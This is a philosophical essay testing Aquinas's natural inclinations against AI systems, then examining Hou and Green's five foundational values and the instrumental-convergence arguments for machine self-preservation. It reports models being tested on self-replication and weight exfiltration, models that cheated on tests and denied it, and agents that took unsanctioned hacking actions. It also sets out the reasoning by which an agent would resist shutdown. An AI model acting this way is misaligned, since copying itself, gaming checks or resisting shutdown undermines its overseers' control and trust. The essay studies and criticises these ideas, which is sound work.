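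The choice of what counts as a model's self matters if the company decides to retrain the model to stop it flattering users. Copying the old weights to an outside server would preserve the pattern of weights and the character, but the instance that made the copy would still end with its task. If the self is the instance, retraining is hardly a threat, because the instance will probably have finished before the new weights are ready. A dog's nature determines what it is saving when it runs from a fire, but a model's designer has to decide what counts as the model's self, or training will determine it by accident.

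The existence of copies doesn't by itself show that a model isn't a substance. A gardener can grow a second willow from a cutting, and the first is still one living thing. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture consists of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists whom the Vatican invited to study AI. Its *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses Immanuel Kant's distinction between organisms and machines. Kant thought a machine has only a "motive force", whereas an organism also has a "formative force" with which it organises its own materials. A damaged willow grows new bark over the wound, but a technician has to replace a server's broken fan. Rocks have no formative force either, yet Aquinas attributes the first inclination to them. For that inclination, Tabaczek's objection about unity is therefore stronger than an objection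 based on formative force.

Tabaczek also classifies the goal-directedness of AI as "teleonomy", the biologist Ernst Mayr's term for behaviour directed by a program. The term doesn't separate machines from animals clearly enough for Tabaczek's argument, because Mayr was writing about living things and thought that behaviour based on a genetic code was no more or less purposive than that of a programmed computer. Tabaczek therefore has to add that engineers impose a machine's program from outside. He accepts that AI systems may develop new dispositions that look like a rudimentary purpose of their own, but says these still depend on what the engineers put in.

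A machine that keeps itself running behaves like a substance in Aquinas's sense, but it may stay on only because that helps it finish a task.

### Having and raising young

Aquinas's second inclination, to sexual union and the raising of offspring, belongs to animals. They perceive a mate or a hungry chick and feel drawn to it. Mating produces a new individual of the same kind, which usually can't look after itself at first.

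The nearest thing in machines to the human inclination to reproduce is self-replication, in which a model creates new copies of itself without an explicit prompt to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the abilities this would require. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers and keeping them running there. None of the five models originally tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded on many of the component tasks.

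The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them.

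These figures overstate what a model could do outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests in a sealed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, and tested each component separately. Real replication would require a model to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate or would spontaneously try to. However, the figures stop in 2025, so they don't cover the stronger models of 2026.

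Some more recent tests again raise the question of what a model's self is. Live in the Future, a website whose figures apparently come from the research organisation Palisade, lists an 81% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude installed a different model, Qwen, on the other machine. An open-weight version of Qwen copied its own weights in 33% of attempts. The exact rates deserve caution because this is a second-hand account, but the difference between the two cases is important because a model that installs a different model is not continuing its own kind.

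Other researchers have studied whether agents copy themselves when nobody mentions copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents managed services on a cluster of computers. A sustained heavy load or a shortage of resources could prompt an agent to create replicas. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) sets similar tasks, such as balancing the load between servers, and its final milestone is for the agent to check that the replicas have solved the original problem. Both papers describe the agent as forming an "intent" to replicate. If so, the agent intends the copies as a means to its assigned task, and it has a reason to delete them once the load falls.

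*SOCK* (2025), which introduces another benchmark, cites earlier reports of agents that replicated from one instance to the next. Such a chain of copies resembles a family more closely, but each copy has the same weights as the last and is complete as soon as it runs, so it does not need to develop or be raised.

Training a successor is closer to parenthood in this respect, because a new model can do almost nothing until it has learned. Inc. Russia reports on a letter from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister, published on 30 November 2026, about AI's current role in this work. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. AISI's leaders acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' own assessments.

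In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, speaks of systems that could "build themselves without human control". "Themselves" is misleading, because the model that does the research stays the same and helps to build another model, which may replace it.

The comparison can work even if the successor isn't a copy. The AI Research Group cites adoption as an example of a human end with no meaningful connection to the individual's survival or reproduction. But adoptive parents act for the child's good, and the figures on Claude's research measure how much work it does, not whom the work is for. Nothing in them suggests that Claude would work differently on an unrelated company's model.

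### Knowing the truth

Only beings with reason can be inclined to know the truth, because a person has to understand that a belief can be true or false before she can want hers to be true.

A language model's initial training resembles the human inclination to know the truth in its results. The model learns to predict text, and because much of the text is true, it picks up a great deal of accurate information. But its training score measures only how well its predictions match the text. If a false quotation from Einstein appears on ten thousand web pages and the correction on ten, a model that predicts the web well will predict the false quotation in most contexts.

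Later training for accuracy narrows the gap by rewarding answers that pass some check, but a model can then learn to pass the check without being accurate. When AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, all of them cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent a method of training models on human feedback, argues that current training produces models that want high scores. The summary of his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. One would expect this if the models had learned to seek the score rather than the truth, although a trained model does not necessarily aim at its training score in general.

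The cheating doesn't prove that the inclination is missing. Students cheat too, and Aquinas would still say that they are inclined to know the truth. Augustine remarked that he had met many people who wanted to deceive and none who wanted to be deceived. A better test is therefore whether the machine would prefer truth to falsehood when both scored equally well. If developers rewarded false answers about geography, the model would probably learn to give them fluently. A child can also learn false geography from bad teachers, but when she finds out, she regards it as a harm to herself.

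Philip Larrey, a philosopher who follows Aristotle and Aquinas, looks for the difference between people and machines in how the human intellect works. In an unpublished conference paper, *Will Technology Help Humanity to Grow and Flourish?* (2020), he draws on Aquinas's idea of *reditio completa*, or "complete return". The intellect can make its own act its object, so people not only know things but know that they know them. Larrey also holds that all human knowledge starts from the judgement that there are things. People make this judgement through their senses, while machines have only sensors. He says that a jogger who turns a corner in a park grasps her surroundings at once, while a machine has to digitise the scene and match the objects with its memory.

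The jogger is a poor example, because her eyes also convert light into signals and her brain processes much that she never notices. Larrey's point about reflection is harder to answer. A model can reread its own answer and correct it, but it processes that answer as more text, much as it would somebody else's. This looks like reflection from the outside, but it doesn't show that the model knows that it knows.

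One of the AI Research Group's two reasons for thinking that language models lack understanding concerns what the models can do. The group cites the AI critics Gary Marcus and Erik Larson, who argue that these models cannot represent causes properly or reason by abduction, which means forming a hypothesis to explain unfamiliar evidence. Arguments of this kind become outdated quickly. A year later, the introduction to Christiano's lectures describes AI as having already automated mathematics.

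The group's other reason comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a sealed room who cannot read Chinese. Someone outside passes in questions in Chinese, and the person looks up the right characters to send back, so the person appears to people outside to understand Chinese. Searle concluded that handling symbols correctly is not enough to understand what they mean. If he is right, even a model that never made a mistake would resemble a knower only in its behaviour, and it could not want the truth because it would not understand what any of its statements meant.

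### Living in society

The other inclination on the third level is to live in society. People need one another, and a community has a common good, which is the good of the whole and is shared by its members.

Chatbots can behave sociably. Tabaczek cites a 2024 experiment in which Mei and colleagues had them play games that economists use to study trust and generosity, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. The chatbots mostly stayed within the human range. Where they differed, they tended to be more cooperative and altruistic than the median person. Tabaczek wants further confirmation of the results, and doubts in any case that such systems have all the dispositions of a person.

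Agents can also act together in ways that their operators never wanted. Christiano and Wiblin describe the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single cyber security challenge 122 times with agents using several models. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that AISI also found that models from both companies had behaved deceptively. Seven months earlier, the UK government had announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

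People can act together just to carry out a burglary, so acting together is not enough for social life. The social inclination Aquinas describes extends to the people the agents attacked, because they too belong to the society in which the agents were acting. A defender of the comparison could reply that human beings also attack each other and are still social. But people depend on company even when they behave badly. A prisoner in solitary confinement often deteriorates, while a model running alone on one computer works as well as it would among a thousand others.

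A better parallel is how people and models learn language. The AI Research Group points out that people depend on others for their language and practices, and a language model gets its language from human writing. This makes the model a product of human society, but it doesn't show that the model needs society after training, or that the good of society is also the model's good.

### Whether a learned disposition is enough

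A functionalist, who looks only at the causal roles of mental states, would say that these comparisons set too strict a standard. On this view, any stable disposition that steers a system towards an end could count as an inclination, regardless of who put it there.

Tabaczek allows that AI systems might have "artificial" virtues, provided that nobody confuses them with human virtues, which he thinks require a rational soul. He uses a deliberately minimal definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power in a way that improves the agent. His example is a spelling corrector that begins to recognise words missing from its general dictionary. Under this definition, he says, it doesn't matter that the corrector's builder chose its goal.

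A thought experiment that Larrey takes from Searle supports the functionalist. Surgeons replace a patient's brain piece by piece with silicon parts, each of which does the job of the piece it replaces. If she still wants food and company after the first operation, it is hard to say which later operation would end her wanting. Searle replies that an artificial brain would need the real brain's power to cause consciousness, and that manipulating symbols does not guarantee this. His reply is a good reason not to infer wants from a language model's output, but it leaves open whether some other machine could have them.

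The functionalist can also appeal to Aquinas's example of a stone. If a stone has an inclination without any inner life, a lack of consciousness doesn't exclude a machine from the first level. It could still exclude a machine from the other two levels, where inclinations depend on perception or understanding.

But the functionalist's definition is too broad for Aquinas's purposes. If all five models that AISI tested cheated because of a stable learned disposition, then by that definition they had an inclination to cheat. Aquinas argues from natural inclinations to goods, so the same argument would make cheating a good for these models. A functionalist can avoid this conclusion by not inferring that the object of an inclination is good. That position is consistent, and it may be enough for an engineer who only wants to predict a system's behaviour, but it gives up the step from inclinations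 to precepts in I-II 94.2.

Tabaczek's thin definition is still tied to the good, because it requires the disposition to improve the agent. But what counts as improving an artefact depends on what people want from it, such as correct spelling. Even if a designer built dispositions that imitated all of Aquinas's inclinations, the reason for building them would still have to come from what is good for people.

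| Level | What the inclination requires | Closest machine counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: staying in being | A single thing that tends to stay what it is because of its nature | A system that keeps itself running or copies its weights | A definite self, and a tendency that comes from the system's own nature |
| Two: having and raising young | Attraction through the senses, and care for a new individual of the same kind | Self-copying, and research on a successor model | Copies need no raising, and nothing shows that the model works for the successor's good |
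| Three: knowing the truth | Understanding, and wanting one's beliefs to be true | Text prediction, and training on answers that pass a check | A preference for truth when falsehood would score as well, and, if Searle is right, any grasp of meaning |
| Three: living in society | A need for other people, and a share in a common good | Cooperative play in economic games, and groups of agents acting together | Any loss to the model from isolation, and a good that it shares with the community |

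## Human inclinations as the target of an AI system's goals

A machine might serve human goods without being inclined to them, as a vet can keep cattle healthy without wanting to eat grass. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports this distinction. On its account, AI systems have only "acquired preferences" and no "inherent values", because natural selection has not shaped them to survive, grow and reproduce, and they have no metabolism to regulate. They can still adopt the values of their designers or users. The paper also compares training to evolution, with users' demands as the selective pressure. A system selected this way would tend to give people what they ask for, which may not be good for them, so a designer who wants it to serve human goods has to specify those goods.

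In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, a workshop paper on AI and moral philosophy, Hou and Green (2023) name five foundational values: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. They were dissatisfied with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the three values that developers of language models usually emphasise, because a developer still has to decide what counts as help or harm. They add that all five of their values appear in one short passage of Aquinas. They don't say which article the passage comes from, but their description fits I-II 94.2.

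### Matching the five values to Aquinas

| Value | Hou and Green's version | Closest part of I-II 94.2 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Food, shelter, health and protection from disasters | Whatever preserves human life or wards off threats to it | The group's survival replaces the person's |
| Sustainable intergenerational existence | Having children and leaving them a liveable environment | The union of male and female and the raising of offspring | The environment is new |
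| Society | Families, care for the sick, division of labour and supply chains | Living in society and not offending others | Society becomes a means of staying alive |
| Education | Schooling and the passing on of culture | Raising offspring, and avoiding ignorance | Education becomes a separate value |
| Truth | Beliefs true enough to live by and to teach | Knowing the truth about God | God drops out |

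The match is close, but the paper makes Aquinas's scheme more biological than it is. Hou and Green trace the scheme to Aristotle's three layers of soul, the lowest of which people share with all living things. In *The Natural Law*, the *Summa* question that contains the passage, Aquinas says people share the first inclination with all substances, not only living things, so it isn't specifically about staying alive.

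Leaving out God changes both which truths to seek and why to seek them. Aquinas thinks a rational being finds its final fulfilment in knowing God. Hou and Green say our ancestors knew few theoretical truths but enough practical ones to survive and raise the next generation. A machine that served truth in this minimal sense would help a farmer predict frost but would have no reason to help her find out whether God exists.

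The five values also belong to groups. Individuals may die in war to protect others, remain childless or spend time outside society, as long as humanity collectively pursues all five values. Aquinas similarly allows some people not to have children. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he argues that different people can meet different needs of a community, as the parts of a body do for the body.

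Hou and Green extend this allowance to survival. A country could let a few hundred patients with a rare disease die without endangering its existence, although each patient would lose a good that Aquinas's first inclination covers. Hou and Green clearly don't want that result, since they classify health and well-being under survival and welcome AI that helps doctors read scans. They also say a fuller version of the five values is the foundation of individual flourishing, but their main argument supports only what the group needs.

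### The argument from absurdity

Hou and Green defend each value by *reductio ad absurdum*, which means assuming the opposite of a claim and deriving an absurd result. For survival, the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose people valued extinction and pursued it.
2. Humanity would die out.
3. Human beings are the only organisms known to make moral evaluations, so nobody would be left to value anything.
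4. People who valued extinction would therefore value the end of valuing, which is a contradiction.

The same conclusion follows for the other four values. If people destroyed the environment or raised no children, humanity would die out more slowly. If everyone chose complete isolation, the division of labour would break down and the present generation would die, and no other would replace it without care or education. People who sought falsehood would drink poison and jump off cliffs.

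However, the fourth step doesn't describe a contradiction. Members of a committee can vote to dissolve it without contradicting themselves, even though that vote will be their last. Someone could likewise judge today that humanity should end. That judgement may be monstrous, but it is consistent, because it doesn't require anyone to make judgements afterwards.

The argument also rules out only the most extreme opposite of each value. People who don't seek truth need not seek falsehood; they may care only about facts that affect their food, and a village of such people would still avoid poison. Everyone would die if everyone chose complete isolation, but a few hermits don't threaten the species.

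A more modest version starts from what people already value. Football, prayer and almost everything else people care about require living people, so almost everyone has a reason to protect what keeps people alive. This version should appeal to a company with customers all over the world, because it doesn't depend on a theory of human nature or on belief in God. But it supports valuing survival only as a means to these other things, and doesn't show that life is good in itself.

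Suppose a plague leaves one woman alive, too old to have children. She sees a faint object through a telescope and wants to know whether it is a comet. Nothing she learns can save the species, so the argument from extinction gives no reason to think the answer is worth having. For Aquinas, knowing it would still be good for her, because truth completes a being with reason. A machine designed to serve human goods would therefore help her focus the telescope, even though one designed only to protect the preconditions of human survival would have nothing left to do for her.

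The argument has one advantage over Aquinas's. It doesn't need God to guarantee that natural inclinations aim at real goods, because Hou and Green ask what humanity would die without, not what people are inclined to. But something can be necessary for survival without being a basic human good. A tribe surrounded by raiders might die out if its members trusted every stranger, yet they would gladly give up their suspicion in safer circumstances.

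### From values to training rules

Hou and Green put the five values at the top of a hierarchy, with intermediate principles below them and specific rules of the form "in X situation, do Y" at the bottom. For example, the intermediate principle of honesty becomes the rule "Do not lie". Developers would train a model using the lower levels, rather than directly on a word such as "survival". They might, for instance, give human raters guidelines for comparing the model's answers. The five values are also supposed to define the other principles, so that a helpful model promotes them and a harmless one doesn't threaten them.

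Suppose two companies want their AI assistants to value truth. The first tells its raters to prefer answers that admit doubt over confident guesses. The second tells its raters to prefer answers that correct every factual error in the user's text. A novelist who has moved the battle of Waterloo to 1820 asks each assistant to improve her dialogue. The first improves it, while the second corrects the date instead. Both companies can trace their rule back to truth, so we can't tell from that value alone which of them went wrong.

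Hou and Green leave such choices to the organisations that build AI, because there are too many specific rules to list apart from the situations they apply to. They say these organisations should develop careful procedures for making the choices. This is reasonable, and Aquinas also leaves many details to human authorities, but it means that the people who run the procedures choose most of what the model learns.

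Conflicts between the values are harder to delegate. A virologist might ask a model which mutations would help a virus spread, so that she can design a vaccine before they occur. Truth and education are reasons to answer, but survival is a reason not to, since someone else could use the same answer to make a weapon. Hou and Green say that survival has to come before flourishing, but survival is also a reason to answer, because the vaccine could save lives. They describe the five values as a network in which each depends on the others, and they don't say how much risk to one is acceptable for the sake of another.

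They consider reducing the network to a single value, such as the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that humankind must exist, but reject this because one rule would hide the other things people need in order to follow it. A single value would remove conflicts between values, but the virologist's question would remain difficult because answering and refusing could each lead to deaths.

As evidence that people already accept the five values, Hou and Green sort the principles of five technology companies under them. None of the companies mentions education, and only OpenAI and Salesforce mention long-term existence. Hou and Green also sort generously, counting OpenAI's "technical leadership" as support for truth and Salesforce's "customer success" as support for society. If the categories are broad enough to include a company's commercial aims, fitting its principles into them is weak evidence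 of moral agreement. Hou and Green also acknowledge that companies may not have found a way to build their stated values into their systems.

### Anthropocentrism and disagreement

Hou and Green accept that their theory is anthropocentric. Other living things matter in it only as means to human existence, so a machine following it would protect bees because crops need them. They say the theory could expand to cover other species, because each has foundational values of its own. Most need to survive and reproduce, social species also need society, and species that pass on a culture need education. Someone would then have to decide between species whose needs conflict.

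A conscious AI would create a more serious difficulty, because the argument from absurdity assumes that valuing would end with humanity. If machines could make moral evaluations, valuing would continue without us, and the argument would no longer give a reason against human extinction. Someone could even use it to defend replacing people with machines that were less likely to die out. Hou and Green allow people to consider whether a conscious AI could become a source of moral value, but not in a way that undercuts the value of human beings. A developer has good reason to accept that restriction, but it assumes that human beings matter for their own sake, and under the argument from absurdity they matter only because they do the valuing.

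The other limitation is that people will interpret the values differently. Hou and Green answer that they aren't seeking a consensus on what the values mean in every situation or on what flourishing means for every person. They think societies can interpret the values in their own ways, as long as the results are compatible enough worldwide for humanity to last. Hou and Green leave open whether an AI system could be aligned for people whose views conflict.

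Aquinas also expects variation, but he distinguishes two causes of it. In *The Natural Law*, he says that the most general principles are the same for everyone, while specific conclusions hold in most cases and fail in some. Sometimes circumstances differ, so a conclusion that is right elsewhere would be wrong. At other times people are mistaken because passion or bad habits have distorted their reason. As an example of such a mistake, he cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans of his time saw nothing wrong with banditry.

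The test of compatibility with human survival can't distinguish these cases. The Germans' raids didn't threaten humanity's existence, so banditry could pass as a local interpretation of what society requires. A developer might let each community adapt the values and have several independent bodies oversee the result. That would prevent one company from imposing its interpretation on everyone, but a community of raiders could still define "society" to exclude the people it robbed. A critic can call this a mistake only by claiming that the victims' good counts too.

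### Orientation to flourishing instead of a list

A Thomist could agree with most of the goods on the list and still object to giving it to a machine, because someone has to rank the items and a system may satisfy the wording without serving its purpose. On this view, a designer should orient the system to human flourishing itself. The system would learn from biology, psychology, sociology and history what human beings are and what is good for them, and act on that knowledge. It would also apply rules with an understanding of their purpose, much as a person who understands why a hospital restricts visiting hours can tell when to make an exception.

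If an AI system's goals are based on natural human inclinations, the standard for them is a fact about human beings rather than anyone's preference, just as a heart that can't circulate blood is defective whatever its owner wants. Preferences seem less reliable as a standard because they change with mood and with how a question is worded, and people sometimes want things that harm them.

A critic might doubt that anyone can know the good objectively, since all knowledge comes from some point of view. The Thomist can answer that physicists are fallible too, yet there are still physical facts for them to get wrong. This answer defends the possibility of facts about flourishing, but it doesn't show how much a machine could learn about them.

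Such facts are hard to read from biology because parts of the body rarely have just one function. Leg muscles help the heart move blood, bones store calcium and make blood cells, and people eat for company and nourishment. Human minds also differ in ways that may benefit a society. The Thomist can accept these examples, since an organ with several functions still has functions, and one nature can allow many temperaments. But when the functions conflict, the system has to determine which matters more, which is the same ranking problem that a system with a list faces.

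A speaker in *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether different minds would converge on one concept of good, argues that someone who had discovered what goodness is should be able to say which constitutions are strictly better, what a being with power over everyone else ought to do, and how to deal with abortion in 2026. The speaker doubts that language models help much with such questions. The test is demanding, since doctors can know that scurvy is bad for people without having a theory of constitutions. But it shows where orientation toward human inclinations would give the least guidance. A machine could learn about vitamin C from medical research, but more research on human beings might not bring the dispute about abortion any closer to resolution.

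A goal of human flourishing also has to exclude some ways of benefiting people. A thief may gain from stealing, and a government may stop a riot by punishing an innocent man. Thomists reply that the thief damages his own well-being by stealing, and that using an innocent person merely as a means is wrong regardless of the benefits. The claim about the thief may be true, but nobody could establish it by measuring his health. Grisez needed a separate principle of morality to condemn the bookkeeper's theft, and an AI system that aims at flourishing would need something similar.

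A hostile owner could retrain a system oriented toward human flourishing. Such a system might still be harder to misuse than one that follows people's preferences, because the owner can change those preferences but not what is good for people. A system that resisted retraining would create a different danger, because its view of flourishing might be wrong. As with Sekatskaya's natural alignment, designers would have to hope that the system had learned the right values. A written list is a cruder guide, but other people can read it and object before anyone trains a model on it.

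### A student who wants to be left alone

Suppose a law student has an exam in ten weeks and asks an AI assistant to help him isolate himself until then. He wants it to tell his friends not to contact him, cancel his weekly dinner with his sister, arrange food deliveries and plan fourteen hours of study a day. An assistant trained mainly to satisfy users would probably do all of this, because it would please him today.

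The five values don't give the assistant a clear reason to hesitate. Education and truth favour the studying. Society seems to count against the isolation, but humanity can do without one student for ten weeks, and Hou and Green say that not everyone has to take part in society all the time. They also warn about technology that distances people from society, and they want a powerful system to respect all five values because its effects could reach the whole species. The value of society would therefore count against encouraging millions of anxious students to drop their friends, but it would give the assistant no reason to mention this student's sister if he were the only user.

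Aquinas would consider how the isolation affects the student himself. Ranking the inclinations by level doesn't settle the student's choice, because knowing the truth and living in society are both on the third level. Aquinas discusses a similar choice in a question about religious orders. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary, members of a community learn from one another's instruction and example, while solitude is better for someone who has already reached perfection in contemplation but dangerous for anyone else. The parallel is loose, because the student is preparing for a law exam rather than contemplating God. But he could also learn from other people, who might notice that he had misread a case or stopped sleeping.

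An assistant aimed at his flourishing would probably ask a few questions first, such as whether he has studied alone before and whether he is avoiding someone. It could then suggest that he plan shorter days, send a message saying he will be slow to reply, and keep the dinner with his sister.

He might listen to all this and still want the original plan. Facts about sleep and friendship could show that the plan is unwise, but not whether an assistant may refuse to help an adult carry it out. Many people would say the assistant should give its opinion once and then help. They might answer differently if he were fourteen or wanted to isolate himself for ten years. Those answers depend on how easily he could undo the harm and how much authority he has over his own life. Neither I-II 94.2 nor the list of five values includes that authority.

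## Natural self-preservation and instrumental self-preservation

Suppose the law student's assistant has one goal, that he pass his exam, and its operator plans to switch it off in week five. If he is less likely to pass without its help, the assistant has a reason to stay on, even if it has no inclination to continue existing. Its self-preservation is instrumental because it depends on a goal that staying on happens to serve. A dog that runs from a burning house doesn't need such a reason. Its self-preservation is natural because it comes from the kind of thing a dog is.

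### The striving to stay in being

Philosophers call a thing's striving to continue existing *conatus*. The idea goes back to the Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC. In book III of *De finibus* ("On Ends", 45 BC), Cicero has the Roman politician Cato explain their view. From birth, an animal feels attached to itself and its constitution, and shrinks from whatever seems to threaten it. Cato's evidence is that newborn animals seek what keeps them healthy before they have felt any pleasure or pain. He argues that they couldn't do this unless they were aware of themselves and loved themselves.

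For the Stoics, then, an animal preserves its constitution, which is more than just being alive. Seneca, a later Stoic, writes in Letter 121 that an infant, a boy and an old man have different constitutions, and that each is attached to the one he has at the time. A human constitution is also rational, so people can outgrow their first impulses. Cato compares those impulses to someone who introduces us to a friend, and says we come to value the friend, wisdom, more than the introducer. A wise person may die for his country, or end his life when it holds mostly things contrary to nature.

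Aquinas holds that every substance strives to preserve its own being. He says in the *Summa* (I 63.3) that a donkey doesn't desire to be a horse, because it would no longer exist if it became one. Replacing the donkey with a better animal would not give it what it strives for. An outside force can overcome a natural inclination without removing it, as when someone throws a stone upwards and the stone stays heavy. People can also act against self-preservation for the sake of a higher good, within moral limits.

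The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) took self-preservation to mean preserving one's own life and body. In *De Cive* (1642), he says that people shun death by an impulse of nature no weaker than the one that moves a stone downwards. Yet he didn't quite consider this impulse irresistible, since he says in the same book that most people would rather lose their lives than suffer insults, and that a son may prefer death to the disgrace of killing his father on a ruler's orders.

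Hobbes also describes something close to instrumental self-preservation. In *Leviathan* (1651), he denies that people have any last end in which they could rest. He argues that they seek "power after power" until they die because they cannot secure their present means of living well without acquiring more. On this account, the desire for power is largely a consequence of a natural fear of death.

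The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) tried to prove that everything strives to preserve itself. The argument takes up propositions 4 to 7 in part III of his *Ethics* (1677):

- Proposition 4: only an external cause can destroy a thing, because the definition of a thing states what it is and contains nothing that would cancel it.
- Proposition 5: things that could destroy each other can't belong to the same subject, since that subject would then contain the means of its own destruction.
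- Proposition 6: each thing strives, as far as it can by its own power, to persevere in its being.
- Proposition 7: this striving is the actual essence of the thing.

The step to proposition 6 is the weakest. A thing with nothing self-destructive in it might carry on existing but not resist when something else destroyed it. Spinoza fills the gap by claiming that every individual thing expresses God's power, a premise few engineers would accept.

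If the striving is a thing's essence, nothing within the thing can override it. Spinoza therefore says that nobody commits suicide from the necessity of his own nature. External causes drive people to it, such as the tyrant's order that Seneca obeyed, or hidden causes that alter the body and imagination. For Spinoza, a body preserves a fixed pattern of motion and rest among its parts. He doubts that a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness was still the same man, because the poet had forgotten so much that he didn't believe he had written his own plays. By that standard, retraining could end a model without anyone switching it off.

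A program written to delete itself at midnight looks like a counterexample to proposition 4. A defender of Spinoza could reply that the programmer is the external cause of the deletion, or that the program's nature is to run until midnight. Neither answer gives any reason to expect the program to resist deletion.

Spinoza also reverses Aquinas's account of how striving relates to the good. He holds that people judge a thing good because they strive for it, whereas Aquinas holds that a natural inclination aims at something that really completes the agent. If a designer built a machine that strove to continue existing, that striving would be enough for its survival to count as good in Spinoza's sense. To call its survival good in Aquinas's sense, the designer would also have to show that the machine had a nature that survival completes.

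### From a final goal to a reason to keep running

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable system would acquire certain sub-goals whatever its main goal was. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists these sub-goals as becoming more efficient, protecting the main goal from change, gaining resources and avoiding destruction or shutdown. In 2012 Bostrom turned this reasoning into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

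The argument for self-preservation has four steps:

1. The agent has a final goal, such as delivering a cup of coffee.
2. It predicts that the goal is more likely to be achieved if it keeps running than if someone switches it off.
3. It chooses actions that make the goal more likely.
4. It therefore has a reason to keep running, and to prevent a shutdown if the attempt would not cost the goal more than it gained.

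An agent can have a reason to preserve itself without valuing survival as an end. Bostrom, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), says that under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that don't care intrinsically about survival would still care about it instrumentally "to some degree".

Step 2 is easy to overlook. The computer scientist Stuart Russell famously argued that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats the point. But if someone else is about to bring the coffee, a robot has no reason to stay alive to fetch it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state this condition explicitly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where they write that a paperclip maximiser has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it.

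Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a mathematical model of the drive for resources. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and its goal may depend on what happens in only some of them. Extra resources can only add to the strategies it has available. It therefore has no reason to leave a region alone just because its goal doesn't depend on what happens there, if taking resources from that region eventually yields more than it uses, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. This resembles Hobbes's "power after power", except that the agent seeks power to achieve its goal, whereas Hobbes's people want it so that they can go on living well.

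### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many goals would make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown. It uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is usually a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

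A hypothetical robot at a junction can go to a kitchen or a garage and stay there for ever, or take a third path and be switched off for ever. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only its final destination matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed among the three destinations in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. If there were 99 places to stay instead of two, being off would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

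The general proof compares sets of possible futures. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with different states playing the same roles. For every reward function that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the larger. So among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards across states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

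One version of the result holds however much the agent discounts the future, but it requires exact symmetries that few environments have. The conclusion about shutdown comes from a version for agents that maximise average reward. Such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any given state. A robot may cross the middle of a room, for example, but it tends not to stay there for ever. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the robot can't leave once it enters, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

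Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's actual score, therefore make it optimal not to go left.

The theorem is valid, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can tell which one it is in.
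- The agent follows an optimal policy, which real systems rarely learn.
- In the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that cared mainly about the next minute would fall outside it.
- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the same rewards, each counted equally.

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they acknowledge these limits. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

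### Objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He uses the example to separate two claims that Bostrom joins together: that certain means would help with many goals, and that agents will probably pursue those means. Concluding that AI threatens humanity's survival requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

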